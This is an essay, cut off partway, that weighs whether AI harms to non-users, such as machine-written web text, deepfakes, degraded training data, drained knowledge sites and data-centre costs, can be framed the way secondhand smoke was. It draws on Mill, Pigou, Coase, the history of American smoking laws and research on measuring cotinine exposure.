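# Framing AI harms as costs imposed on non-users: the secondhand smoke precedent and the evidence it would take

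## Personal choice, harm to others, and what has to be shown

Secondhand smoke is smoke that people breathe in from someone else's smoking. For much of the twentieth century, the public argument over cigarettes was about whether smoking made smokers ill and whether adults who knew the danger should be free to smoke. Between about 1970 and 2006, nonsmokers, doctors, judges and legislators came to treat smoking as something that smokers did to other people. Research on secondhand smoke was central to this change.

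People have since made a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count residents with higher utility bills near data centres, and artists whose work is used to train AI models, among the people who bear the technology's costs and usually get none of its profits. The smoking precedent appeals to those who want lawmakers to act on such costs, but whether it applies depends on what researchers can show.

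### The same smoker, described twice

An adult who smokes at her office desk is risking her own lungs for a pleasure she values, and she is also filling a shared room with smoke that the colleague at the next desk has to breathe. If she were risking only her own health, her doctor or her sister could still plead with her to quit, but he would be meddling if he complained. He has a complaint on his own behalf only because he has to breathe her smoke.

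The Christian Science Monitor's *Smokers vs. nonsmokers* reported a dispute of this kind in 1983, in an office where two women shared one room with about 35 colleagues. The newspaper described it as a clash between the right to smoke at work and the right not to inhale smoke there.

Scholars of political communication call such a description a frame. *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a web page, quotes Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent in order to favour a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. The two frames that matter here are "the user's choice" and "harm to others". Choosing a frame does not settle any facts, but the harm-to-others frame depends on the factual claim that secondhand smoke injures the people who breathe it, which could have turned out to be false.

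### Mill's rule and the economist's externality

The harm-to-others frame has force in liberal societies largely because of the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may restrict a competent adult's liberty only to prevent harm to other people. Mill wrote that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Friends may reason with him or beg him to stop, but neither the law nor public opinion should force him. Mill exempted children because adults must protect them from their own actions as well as from other people's.

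Mill thought harm to others was necessary to justify interference, but not always sufficient. For example, the winner of a competitive examination disappoints everyone who loses, but society rightly does not intervene unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

Economists call harm to bystanders an externality, a term for any cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price leaves out. Arthur Pigou described the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* without using the word. One person sells a service to another and in the process does a "disservice" to third parties, who have no practical way to enforce compensation. One of his examples was factory smoke, which left townspeople paying for damaged buildings, laundry and extra artificial light. Pigou thought the state could correct the problem with a tax. Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*,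 replied that economists in Pigou's tradition had misdescribed the choice. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because stopping the smoke hurts the factory, and that the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. In his best-known example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3 in lost payment. The herd ends up the same size either way. This result holds only if bargaining is free. Bargaining is expensive when smoke reaches a great many people, and Coase allowed that government regulation might then do better, though he also expected that doing nothing would often be cheaper than regulating.

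People conflate the harm principle with the externality, but an argument from one can succeed where an argument from the other lacks the evidence it needs. Donna Shimp, a New Jersey Bell employee who was allergic to cigarette smoke, asked the Superior Court of New Jersey to make the company stop her colleagues from smoking on the job. Her case, *Shimp v. New Jersey Bell Telephone Co* (1976), was the first in the state to raise the issue. She won, and the law review note *Torts-Nonsmokers' Rights* traces the injunction to an employee's common-law right to a safe workplace. She needed evidence that smoke harms nonsmokers, but nobody had to work out what the smoke cost her in dollars. The evidence included an affidavit from a former Surgeon General, according to the legal database Tobacco Control Laws.

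A cost argument can also justify a tax without a ban. Cars wear out roads, so Britain taxed petrol and motor cars and spent the proceeds on roads, and Pigou approved without thinking that anyone should stop driving. He took the same view of alcohol, whose true cost includes extra police and prisons. Mill held that a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree. The two positions are compatible, because Mill was objecting to a tax that punishes drinkers for their taste, and Pigou's tax charges them for what they cost other people.

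Neither Mill nor Pigou would count every loss as a relevant harm. When a better production process cuts prices, the owners of the old machines lose money, but Pigou argued that buyers gain as much as those owners lose, so there is no cost to society as a whole. An illustrator whose clients switch to cheaper generated pictures has suffered a real loss, but on Mill's and Pigou's reasoning she looks more like the losing examination candidate than the smoker's colleague. A complaint that a company trained its model on her drawings without asking is separate and stronger. Faivre and Cen do include labour displacement in their survey of AI's externalities, though they concede that economists have no single agreed definition of an externality.

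### Who counts as a non-user

Here, a non-user is a person who bears an effect of an AI system without having chosen to use it in that instance. People who use AI can therefore also be non-users. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is still a non-user when a stranger sends round a faked recording of his voice, just as a smoker on a bus can breathe in another passenger's smoke.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why non-users need separate attention. They cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. They expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to outsiders, because the company's own losses are not proportionate to that harm. Pedestrians also can't withhold a purchase from a company whose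 cars they distrust, as a buyer can.

### Five links, in a smoky office

Suppose a nonsmoker in that single-room office says that her colleagues' smoke is injuring her and that the employer should do something. Her case has five steps (exposure, effect, attribution, burden and remedy) and can fail at any of them.

Exposure means that she takes in the smoke. One colleague smoking beside an open window would expose her to less of it than ten smoking around her desk, so an investigator would want to measure the smoke in the air or, better, in her body.

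Effect means that this much smoke can make a person ill. Epidemiologists usually express it as a relative risk, which is the rate of an outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. If 10 of 10,000 nonsmokers in smoke-free offices develop a disease, and 12 of 10,000 nonsmokers in smoky offices do, the relative risk is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. The two extra cases could easily be due to chance. The usual 95 per cent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.5 to 2.8. With a hundred times as many people and the same rates, it would shrink to roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

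A bigger study does not remove confounding, in which a third factor linked to both exposure and outcome produces a misleading association. If smoky offices also tend to be dusty and pay badly, dust or poverty may account for the extra cases. Confounding can also hide a real harm. Pigou discussed statistics in which districts where many mothers worked in factories had no more infant deaths than others, and sometimes had fewer. He thought the work did injure children, but that mothers took it because they were poor, and that without their wages their families might be even poorer, which was also bad for the baby.

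Attribution ties the harm to a particular source. Even if smoke causes a disease in general, one woman's illness may come from her husband's smoking at home or have no identifiable cause. Attribution also requires identifying whose smoke it was, which is easy in an office, where everyone can see who is smoking. This is harder with AI, because readers often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a paragraph, and several firms may have contributed to a single output. Faivre and Cen describe a supply chain that runs from the people who assemble training data to the companies that release the finished tools, and find it difficult to say who along it should pay.

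Burden is the total harm across everyone affected. Two extra cases per 10,000 workers means far less than one expected case in an office of 37 people, but 10,000 cases across 50 million exposed workers. Relative risk alone cannot give that total, which also depends on how common the disease is without exposure and how many people breathe the smoke. Shimp could win without such a figure, but anyone setting a corrective tax needs one, because the tax should roughly match the harm that each additional unit of the activity does to others.

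Remedy means that the proposed rule would reduce the harm without imposing too great a burden. The employer could move desks, improve the ventilation, send smokers outside or ban smoking in the building. Moving desks looked unlikely to help in the office the Christian Science Monitor described, because it had only one room. Sending smokers outside is an unusually good remedy, since it removes most of the exposure and still lets them smoke. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for AI-generated text, which anyone can paste onto a web page.

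### The AI harms in question

Five kinds of harm are candidates for the same treatment:

- Machine-written text on the web. People publish the output of language models, programs that learn from large amounts of writing to produce more of it, and readers who came for something else spend time on it or believe its errors.
- Synthetic media depicting real people. Someone uses AI to make or alter images, audio or video so that a real person appears to say or do what they never did (a deepfake), and that person suffers for it, as may the audience who believe it.
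- Degraded training corpora. A training corpus is the body of text or images from which a model learns. Developers who gather web pages pick up generated ones as well, so one company's output may spoil another's raw material.
- Drained knowledge sites. People take their questions to a chatbot instead of a public website, and the answer stays in a private conversation where nobody else can find it.
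- Data-centre costs to neighbours. The buildings that house AI computing draw heavily on local electricity and water, and residents pay part of the price of supplying them.

These do not all suit the same argument. Deepfakes fit the language of rights. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxation suits rights-based harms such as the loss of privacy, and a fee per fake would be an odd remedy for a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic film. Deepfakes also differ from smoking because the company that supplies the tool is usually not the one that makes the fake. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two readings of Mill that have different implications here. Society may restrict only harmful conduct on the first reading, but on the second it may also restrict harmless conduct where doing so prevents harm. Mill would not ban the sale of poisons, which have innocent uses as well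 as murderous ones, but he accepted a warning label and a register of each buyer's name and stated purpose. Requiring AI companies to mark generated images, or to keep records of who made them, would be in the same spirit.

Knowledge sites that have lost their contributors are at the other extreme. Pigou observed that a lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street, a benefit to passers-by for which the householder collects nothing. A question answered in public likewise helps people who search for it later. When people stop asking in public, those searchers lose something of value. An economist can try to estimate how much, but it is hard to name anyone who has wronged them.

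Data centres are a mixed case. Some of the rise in a neighbour's electricity bill comes from ordinary competition for a scarce good, which Pigou's reasoning about prices would largely set aside. Faivre and Cen add that utilities build for the expected demand from data centres and, if it falls short, may spread the cost over other customers with a regulator's approval. A household's bill can then rise even if the household uses no more power.

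Some serious harms are not on the list because they fall on users rather than bystanders. An adult who depends on a chatbot so heavily that sleep, work and friendships suffer may be worse off than anyone who reads a bad machine-written article, but that adult chose to use it. Under Mill's rule, others may warn the user and argue with them. If the user neglects their children, the children are bystanders, and society may hold the user to the duty to care for them. Acting against the dependence itself needs another justification. The user may be a child, whom Mill's rule never covered, or the company may be profiting from excess, which Mill called "a real evil" in the liquor trade and considered sufficient reason to restrict dealers.

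The same limit applies to tobacco policy. In *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure*, Lund and Saebo (2024) consider Norway, where smokers keep to designated areas and, according to the paper, probably pay enough in cigarette taxes to cover the costs they impose on others. Any tighter rule there has to be justified mainly by the smoker's own good or by keeping young people from starting, and daily smoking among young Norwegians has already fallen to 1 or 2 per cent. Among smokers in the Norwegian sample, 48 per cent had low or very low interest in quitting.

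## The historical record: how smoking became a question of harm to others

Arizona restricted smoking in government buildings, health facilities and other public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975. The first major studies of lung cancer in nonsmokers married to smokers did not appear until 1981, so legislators in both states acted without direct evidence that other people's smoke causes cancer. Research may still have mattered. Doctors already knew that smoking killed smokers, which made it easy to suspect that the smoke in the air was harmful too, and the later studies may have helped turn mild restrictions into outright bans.

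| Year | Laws, votes and rulings | Research and official statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | | Surgeon General Steinfeld's call for bans in confined public places |
| 1973 | Arizona's restrictions | |
| 1975 | Minnesota Clean Indoor Air Act | |
| 1976 | Donna Shimp's victory over New Jersey Bell | |
| 1978 | Defeat of California's Proposition 5 | Roper survey for the Tobacco Institute |
| 1979 | Defeat of a Dade County, Florida, ordinance | |
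| 1980 | Defeat of California's Proposition 10 | |
| 1981 | | First major studies of nonsmokers married to smokers |
| 1986 | Some restriction in 41 states by this date | Surgeon General's report on involuntary smoking |
| 1990 | Smoke-free rule for domestic flights | |
| 1992 | | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report |
| 1994 | Workplace laws in California and Utah | |
| 2006 | | Surgeon General Carmona: "The debate is over" |

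### The first laws

Complaints about other people's smoke are much older than the 1970s. James I of England wrote in 1604 that a smoking husband might leave his wife in "a perpetuall stinking torment". Around 1900 American campaigners won bans on cigarettes, but they mostly wanted to save boys and other smokers from the habit. According to *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 2000 report, eleven states had some general law against cigarettes by 1901, and several banned sales to adults. Legislators repealed the bans between 1909 and 1927. Soldiers had smoked during the First World War, and campaigners for repeal in Kansas asked why cigarettes good enough for men fighting in France were not good enough for them at home.

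On January 11, 1971, seven years to the day after a federal report linked smoking to lung cancer, Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld made bystanders central to the argument over smoking. In a speech quoted in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Clean Indoor Air Laws*, he said it was "high time to ban smoking from all confined public places", including restaurants, theatres, aeroplanes, trains and buses. He was much more cautious about the science, saying that evidence was accumulating that nonsmokers "may have untoward effects" from a neighbour's smoke. The National Cancer Institute (2020) traces concern about secondhand smoke to Steinfeld, who worried that even a low dose of so powerful a carcinogen could be harmful.

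Steinfeld argued mostly from rights. He wanted a bill of rights for nonsmokers and proposed calling the right to smoke a "right to pollute". The historian Sarah Milov notes in a broadcast interview, BackStory's *Smoking or Non?*, that he also argued that nonsmokers were the majority. More than half of American men and over 70 per cent of women did not smoke, and Steinfeld called them a silent majority, borrowing President Nixon's phrase. Nixon's administration asked him to resign at the start of the second term, apparently under pressure from the tobacco lobby.

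Private citizens were already organising. Clara Gouin, a stay-at-home mother in Maryland, and her friends decided to remove the ashtrays from their houses, which in 1970 could make a woman look like a bad hostess. They founded the Group Against Smoking Pollution (GASP), and Milov told Marketplace that within a year it had sent out more than 500 kits for starting new chapters. A California group took the same name in 1976 and later became Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. At an international conference in New York in 1975, a lawyer for another group, Action on Smoking and Health, placed nonsmokers in a line of rights movements that included those of black Americans, women and homosexuals. Milov criticises the comparison in *Nonsmokers, Unite!*, Bunk's extract from her book. The activists were mostly white and middle class, and they rarely considered that restrictions would weigh more on poor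 people and racial minorities, who relied more on public facilities.

The Minnesota law is the best-documented early success. *Shifting Tides* (Tsoukalas, Ibrahim and Glantz, 2003) traces the campaign to Edward Brandt, a former state senator who had grown tired of smoke-filled committee rooms. Brandt became president of the Association for Non-Smokers Rights, founded in February 1973. Its members surveyed restaurants in Minneapolis and St Paul and found many owners willing to set aside nonsmoking tables if enough customers asked. Before the 1974 election Brandt wrote to every legislative candidate asking for a public commitment, and 51 gave one. The House passed the bill by 78 votes to 54 in March 1975.

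The act aimed to protect "the public health, comfort and environment", and comfort did much to shape its rules. It barred smoking in public places except in designated areas, but a restaurant with a single room could comply by reserving one side of it. Factories and warehouses were exempt unless crowding or poor ventilation made the smoke harmful to the health and comfort of nonsmoking employees. Smokers who violated the act faced a fine of up to $100, but legislators removed the fine for owners who declined to enforce the rule. When the association surveyed offices later that year, 66 per cent of the nonsmokers said that smoke affected them, and they complained of headaches and irritated eyes, noses and lungs.

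The bill's sponsor, Representative Phyllis Kahn, attributed its passage to the association, the simplicity of the law and the replacement of older legislators who smoked by younger nonsmokers. The tobacco companies also stayed out of the fight, which they never did again. Tsoukalas and his co-authors give little credit to research, and because they are allies of the antismoking movement, there is little reason to think they have understated the role research played.

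Support for restrictions was also rising nationally. Polling by the firm Chilton, reproduced on the SourceWatch wiki page *Public favors smoking restrictions*, found that the share of smokers who wanted limits on smoking in public rose from 42 per cent in 1970 to 51 per cent in 1975. Among people who had never smoked, it rose from 68 to 82 per cent.

Science still mattered indirectly. People who accepted that cigarette smoke gave smokers cancer could easily suspect that the same smoke was harming them in a committee room, where it also stung their eyes. People exposed to others' use of AI usually have neither an established danger to users to reason from nor an irritation they can feel. A machine-written article is not known to injure the person who generated it, and a reader who wastes ten minutes on it may never notice what happened.

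### The industry's answers

In 1978 the Roper Organization surveyed the public for the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette industry's lobbying body. Nearly six in ten people thought smoking was hazardous to nonsmokers' health, including more than two-thirds of nonsmokers and nearly half of smokers. Roper warned the Institute that this was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced, because people who thought a smoker's risks to himself were his own business took a different view of what he did to others. *ROPER SURVEY 780000 HIGHLIGHTS OF THE STUDY* (1978), a handwritten summary dated that March, records a related fear that antismoking groups would soon convince nonsmokers that smoke was harming them, and lists strategies for stopping those groups. But Roper's own figures show that most people already believed this three years before the 1981 studies of bystanders, so those studies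 cannot explain how the belief arose.

The companies preferred that smokers and nonsmokers sort things out politely, without a law. In 1975 the president of the Tobacco Institute told an audience that restrictions would turn millions of Americans into "second class citizens", relegated to the back of planes, trains and buses. Milov recounts that the industry then recruited a prominent civil rights lawyer, Charles Morgan, to attack an ordinance in Newport News, Virginia, that only required restaurants to have a nonsmoking section. Morgan argued that it violated rights of property, speech and free association. Another argument was that a government allowed to regulate the air would soon send an official to adjust the shower temperature.

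Another response was accommodation, usually through separate sections or better ventilation. Some Utah legislators in the 1990s debated stricter ventilation standards as a substitute for a smoking law, and New Jersey's casinos still cite ventilation to defend their exemption from the state's ban. R. J. Reynolds also funded smokers' rights groups, and in the 1990s it secretly created a broader coalition against regulation, Get Government Off Our Back, which legislators and the public could support without knowing that a cigarette company was behind it.

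These answers made sense if smoke was only a nuisance. Someone bothered by a smell can reasonably accept an apology or a table across the room, and a ban looks excessive. If the smoke causes cancer, an apology does nothing to prevent it, and a separate table helps only if the smoke doesn't reach it. The industry therefore had reason to fear Roper's result, even though an opinion poll is not evidence about disease.

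The industry was more successful at the ballot box than in Minnesota. California voters rejected Proposition 5 in 1978 and Proposition 10 in 1980, which would have limited smoking in workplaces and public places. Cigarette companies spent heavily against both, and each lost by less than ten percentage points. In Dade County, Florida, in 1979, industry opponents spent more than $1 million against a proposal for nonsmoking sections in restaurants, while its supporters spent $5,000. The proposal lost by 820 votes out of more than 192,000. Such a narrow loss despite the difference in spending suggests that the nonsmokers' cause was already popular, but not popular enough to overcome the industry's money.

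### What the research changed

In Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *2026 Message from the President and CEO* (2026), the group's president writes that in the 1970s and 1980s there was no strong evidence that secondhand smoke was more than a nuisance. This is an unusual concession for an advocacy group, and it is credible because the group has no motive to understate its early case. The group also credits research with speeding up the movement, but that claim is more convenient for it and needs checking against the dates.

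The research came late relative to state smoking laws. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota's Clean Indoor Air Act turns 50* (2025) reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia had restricted smoking to some extent by 1986, the year Surgeon General C. Everett Koop issued the first federal report devoted to involuntary smoking. The 1981 studies may have encouraged some of those laws, but Koop's report could not have caused them.

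The report weakened the case for smoking sections. Koop concluded that separating smokers from nonsmokers within the same air space "may reduce, but does not eliminate" the nonsmokers' exposure. Activists who had spent a decade asking for nonsmoking sections in restaurants now had an official reason to ask for entirely smoke-free restaurants, and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights dates its move towards fully smoke-free buildings to this point. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988, and a wider rule of February 25, 1990, covered nearly all the others. Koop's argument applies very well to plane cabins, where nobody can leave and everyone shares the air.

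Economic and political pressures also favored smoking restrictions. Shimp, the telephone company employee, had worn a gas mask at work before she sued. Her company banned smoking around its sensitive equipment but not around its staff. After winning, she advised businesses on smoking rules and told them that smokers were expensive because they took more breaks, damaged equipment and fell ill more often. Milov thinks this argument was especially effective in the 1980s, when companies were worried about foreign competition. It did not depend on smoke harming nonsmokers. Smokers were also becoming a smaller share of voters. Anyone who credits research alone for the restrictions has to explain why these trends did not matter.

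In December 1992 the EPA classified secondhand smoke as a Class A carcinogen, its category for substances known to cause cancer in people. Tobacco companies opposed the assessment and also attacked individual researchers. Landman and Glantz describe the strategies that companies used against scientists whose work supported tobacco control. Their main example is Glantz himself, which is a reason for care, but their evidence comes from the companies' internal documents. The attacks suggest that the companies expected the research to influence policy. Several state legislatures took up workplace smoking bills soon after the EPA report appeared. In a lawsuit over the report, a federal judge rejected its lung cancer findings, but an appeals court set that ruling aside.

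### Six state legislatures

Apollonio and Bero (2009), in *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, tried to measure how scientific testimony affected those debates. They found eleven states that had passed or amended a law on smoking in private workplaces between 1992 and 2002, but only five had kept usable records of hearings and floor debates. Six other states had considered bills and rejected them, and the only one of these that had kept records, North Dakota, became the sixth case.

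Three coders read all the testimony and sorted each sentence into one or more categories of argument: science and health, economics, ideology, and government procedure. Two coders then scored each law out of 42, giving up to four points for each of eight kinds of place, from government offices to bars, and up to five points each for penalties and enforcement. A law lost points if it stopped towns from passing stricter rules, which is known as preemption.

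| State | Law score, out of 42 | Outside participants | Main terms for private workplaces and restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 33 | 67 | Separate areas in workplaces; no smoking in restaurants |
| South Dakota | 17 | 28 | No smoking in workplaces, or in restaurants without alcohol |
| Florida | 14 | 42 | Separate areas in both, with small restaurants exempt |
| Oregon | 12 | 28 | Separate areas in both, with small restaurants exempt |
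| Louisiana | 4 | 3 | A posted policy and an effort to accommodate everyone |
| North Dakota | 0 | 12 | None, because the bill failed |

States where a larger share of the argument was about science tended to have stronger laws. The correlation was 0.921, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With only six states, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect. It is also unclear from the correlation which way the influence ran.

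Utah illustrates the difficulty. Its legislators appointed a task force to study secondhand smoke before they debated the law, which made it almost certain that they would discuss the science at length. But they may have appointed it because they were already inclined to act, since Utah is largely Mormon and the Mormon church had opposed tobacco for generations. In Louisiana, a Tobacco Institute lobbyist sat with legislators in committee and dictated amendments line by line, until a bill to eliminate workplace smoking required little more than a sign. Hardly anybody was there to cite research. More evidence might have helped, but only if health advocates had been in the room to present it.

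The number of outside participants predicts the strength of a state's law as well as the use of scientific argument does. On Apollonio and Bero's counts, the correlation between outside participants and law scores is about 0.93. Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007), in *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, had already reported from the same six states that stronger laws went with more participation, and that the use of ideological arguments had no clear relationship with the outcome. Participation and scientific argument rose together, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. Supporters outnumbering opponents does not explain the pattern, since in Utah 20 witnesses favoured tobacco control and 21 opposed it.

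The best support for the idea that science influenced smoking laws comes from the Dakotas, which Apollonio and Bero regard as politically similar. South Dakota's legislators talked far more about the evidence and passed a law, while North Dakota's mostly discussed whether businesses could solve the problem themselves. But South Dakota also had more than twice as many outside witnesses.

It is also unclear what kind of influence such a correlation would show. The coders counted hostile remarks about the research as scientific argument, so a witness who called the EPA's report bad science added to the total. Most of the scientific argument was unsophisticated, and many speakers only mentioned that studies existed. Apollonio and Bero suggest that participants in the successful states may have tacitly agreed that the question should be decided on evidence. If so, persuading legislators to treat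 smoking as a health question may have mattered more than any particular finding. The two researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect and that they did not control for political culture, lobbying or campaign money.

### Whose health were the activists protecting?

Bayer and Colgrove (2002), in *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke*, criticized activists in the 1970s for pushing for sweeping prohibitions based on "suggestive and incomplete evidence". They also charged that the activists and their public health allies, while worried about bystanders, used the restrictions to make cigarettes less acceptable so that smokers would smoke less. The campaigners needed this indirect route because Americans are hostile to policies that openly protect adults from themselves.

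The second charge is easy to support from the campaigners' own words. *Tobacco*, a tobacco control account published by the Berkeley Media Studies Group, calls protection of the "innocent victim" a winning strategy, adopted after education and persuasion had achieved little. *Tobacco Control, Stigma and Public Health* (Bayer and Stuber, 2006) quotes the Massachusetts tobacco programme's complaint that people who can smoke almost anywhere have little incentive to quit. It also quotes California's aim of making smoking abnormal, which campaigners call denormalization. The libertarian magazine *Reason* had made a harsher version of the charge in 1991, describing nonsmokers' rights as a "guise" under which activists imposed their own habits on less educated people. Bayer, in contrast, is not a libertarian and wants less smoking.

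Bayer and Colgrove are right about what activists demanded, but the strongest defense of the movement is that the laws it won in the 1970s were more modest. Minnesota set aside part of the room for nonsmokers in 1975 and did not extend its ban to restaurants and bars until 2007. Incomplete evidence is a reasonable basis for a rule that imposes only a small burden, such as a short walk for a smoker. On this view, Steinfeld asked for too much in 1971, but legislators passed roughly proportionate rules and strengthened them as the evidence improved.

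A defender can also point out that the activists' suspicion proved correct. The National Cancer Institute now lists lung cancer and heart disease in adults, and asthma and pneumonia in children, among the effects of secondhand smoke. This supports the policy more than it supports the activists' judgment, since they could not have known it at the time. People who act early on weak evidence are sometimes wrong, and historians rarely write about the scares that faded.

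On Mill's principle, a law that prevents harm to others is legitimate even if its supporters are also glad that it helps smokers quit. Their hidden motive becomes a problem when the harm to others is too small to justify the law and they still cite that harm. An AI campaigner whose real concern is adults who depend on chatbots might be similarly tempted to talk about data centres' water use because it is an easier argument to make, and her figures would deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

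Describing smoking as a harm to bystanders stigmatised smokers, an effect that people who used the argument seldom considered. Joseph Califano, a former health secretary, accused smokers of "slow motion murder", and the New York Times ran an editorial headed "Smoking Your Wife to Death". Bayer and Stuber observe that this was more stigmatising than telling smokers they were harming themselves. Educated people were quitting faster, so the stigma increasingly fell on the poor. Bayer and Stuber do not conclude that the approach was wrong, since it may have reduced smoking and saved lives, but they think public health officials should have given more thought to whether it was.

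### Parks and beaches

By the 1990s, activists were applying the bystander argument outdoors, where smoke disperses. Bayer and Bachynski (2013), in *Banning Smoking In Parks And On Beaches*, counted bans in 843 American parks and on 150 beaches between 1993 and 2011. Local activists won most of them, often with little enthusiasm from the large national health charities, which preferred higher cigarette taxes and stronger indoor rules.

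The simplest justification was that the smoke itself was dangerous. John Banzhaf, the head of Action on Smoking and Health, said during a dispute in New York's suburbs, "If you can smell it, it may be killing you." Simon Chapman and Andrew Hyland, both editors of the journal *Tobacco Control*, reviewed the research for an Australian agency in 2010 and concluded that outdoor smoke is more transient because it is less confined and can disperse quickly. Chapman had earlier called the evidence of risk "flimsy". In reply to a previous article by Chapman, James Repace, a secondhand smoke consultant, had argued that people in some outdoor places, which might include café terraces and queues, may breathe as much smoke as they would indoors. The two positions are compatible, and they support a rule about distance or crowding better than a ban on a whole beach, since a nonsmoker at the next café table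 has a serious complaint and one fifty metres down the beach does not.

Litter was another reason. Volunteers on California's shores had picked up 5.5 million cigarette butts since the late 1980s, and butts made up about 40 per cent of the items they collected, though little of the weight. Dirty sand is a burden on other people, but researchers who looked for poisoned wildlife found no well-documented cases of animals eating butts, and reports of children who swallowed them described few serious effects. The remaining complaint is the mess, which a city can address with bins and fines.

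Campaigners also argued that children who see adults smoking are more likely to start. A 2003 review found only two studies outside schools that supported the idea. In 2012 a representative of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids told Bayer and Bachynski that outdoor bans probably would reduce smoking, but that they lacked the scientific evidence that cigarette taxes had. An official of the American Lung Association said campaigners got into trouble when they linked the bans to a health outcome.

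Public opinion still changed quickly. Gallup found that 40 per cent of Americans favoured banning smoking in all public places in 2008, and 59 per cent did in 2011. Some supporters were willing to do without the evidence. When New York City's ban on smoking in parks took effect in 2011, Gotham Gazette's *Whatever the Science Shows, Banning Smoking in Parks Makes Sense* supported it. In 2013 Time's *Antismoking Advocates Have Misused Science* treated Bayer and Bachynski's paper as proof that the political left could abuse evidence as readily as the right.

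Bayer said in PBS NewsHour's *The real reasons behind public smoking bans* that officials wanted people to smoke less for their own good but wouldn't say so. He and Bachynski think hiding this motive is dangerous for public health agencies, which depend on public trust. They want advocates of outdoor bans to admit that harm to third parties alone can justify little.

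## Measuring exposure: smoke in the body and machine-written text on the web

A complaint about secondhand smoke begins with the claim that the smoke reached the person complaining. The smell of smoke in an office doesn't show how much of it she has inhaled, but by the 1980s researchers had a chemical test for exposure. The body breaks nicotine down into cotinine, which stays in the blood, saliva and urine much longer than nicotine does. Apart from traces in a few vegetables, people get nicotine only from tobacco and products made from it, so cotinine in a nonsmoker's saliva is good evidence that she has breathed someone else's smoke.

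Tweedie and Mengersen (1992), in *Lung cancer and passive smoking*, reviewed estimates that exposed nonsmokers have 0.6 to 1 per cent as much cotinine as smokers. Nonsmokers married to smokers had about three times as much cotinine as other nonsmokers. Because the other nonsmokers were also exposed, a study that compares the two groups underestimates the harm from secondhand smoke.

Some researchers estimated the cancer risk from the dose. Suppose an exposed nonsmoker has 1 per cent of a smoker's cotinine, and that smokers get lung cancer at 12 times the normal rate, an excess of 11. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the nonsmoker's excess is 1 per cent of 11, or 0.11. Dividing by 1.5, to allow for the different speeds at which smokers and nonsmokers clear cotinine, gives an excess of about 0.07, or a relative risk of 1.07. Other reasonable inputs gave figures from 1.03 to 1.10, while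 reviews of nonsmokers married to smokers had found 1.3 to 1.5. Tweedie and Mengersen thought that newer studies and better corrections brought the estimates for spouses down to the range calculated from dose. But the dose calculation uses nicotine as a stand-in for the carcinogens in smoke, and the smoke drifting off a burning tip may not contain the two in the same proportions as the smoke a smoker inhales. Cotinine is therefore much better evidence that someone was exposed than of how much harm follows.

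Cotinine is also good for tracking exposure over time. The US government regularly draws blood from a national sample for its health surveys, and Chen, Burton and colleagues (2010), in *Recent trends in exposure to secondhand smoke in the United States population*, report that nonsmokers' cotinine fell by about 70 per cent between 1988 and 2002. It then levelled off, averaging 0.06 nanograms per millilitre in 2001–2002 and 0.05 in 2005–2006, a difference that could easily be chance. By then 45 per cent of nonsmokers had too little for the laboratory to detect. Smoking laws cannot explain the whole decline, since the share of Americans who smoked also fell, from 28 per cent in 1988 to 20.8 per cent in 2006.

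The surveys also showed which nonsmokers were still exposed to smoke. In 2005–2006, children aged 4 to 11 averaged 0.08 ng/mL of cotinine in their blood, against 0.05 for adults. Children are exposed to smoke mostly in homes and cars, where workplace laws do not apply. Black nonsmokers averaged 0.11 and white nonsmokers 0.05, although part of that difference may arise because Black nonsmokers metabolize nicotine more slowly.

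New York's experience shows why a marker is a better measure of exposure than self-reports. The state made indoor workplaces smoke-free in 2003. A year later, nonsmoking staff in restaurants, bars and bowling alleys reported 98 per cent less smoke at work, but the cotinine in their saliva had fallen by only 78 per cent. Some were probably still exposed to smoke at home or elsewhere, and some may have overstated the reduction at work.

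### The 16 Cities Study

Cotinine does not show where a person was exposed to smoke, and in the 1990s that question became central to a regulatory fight. In April 1994 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed extensive restrictions on smoking at work. Its estimates of lung cancer risk came from people married to smokers, so it had to assume that workers were exposed to at least as much smoke on the job as those spouses were at home. If workplace exposure were much lower, the case for the rule would be weaker.

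Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, used internal company documents to trace the industry's involvement in this study of secondhand smoke exposure. A 1991 plan for the Tobacco Institute recommended gathering data to show that typical workplace exposures were "too low to support the notion of a significant risk". The industry's research fund, the Center for Indoor Air Research, approved about $1.6 million for the study. R. J. Reynolds scientists designed it, collected the samples and ran the laboratory tests. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, presented the results to OSHA without disclosing the full extent of the company's role.

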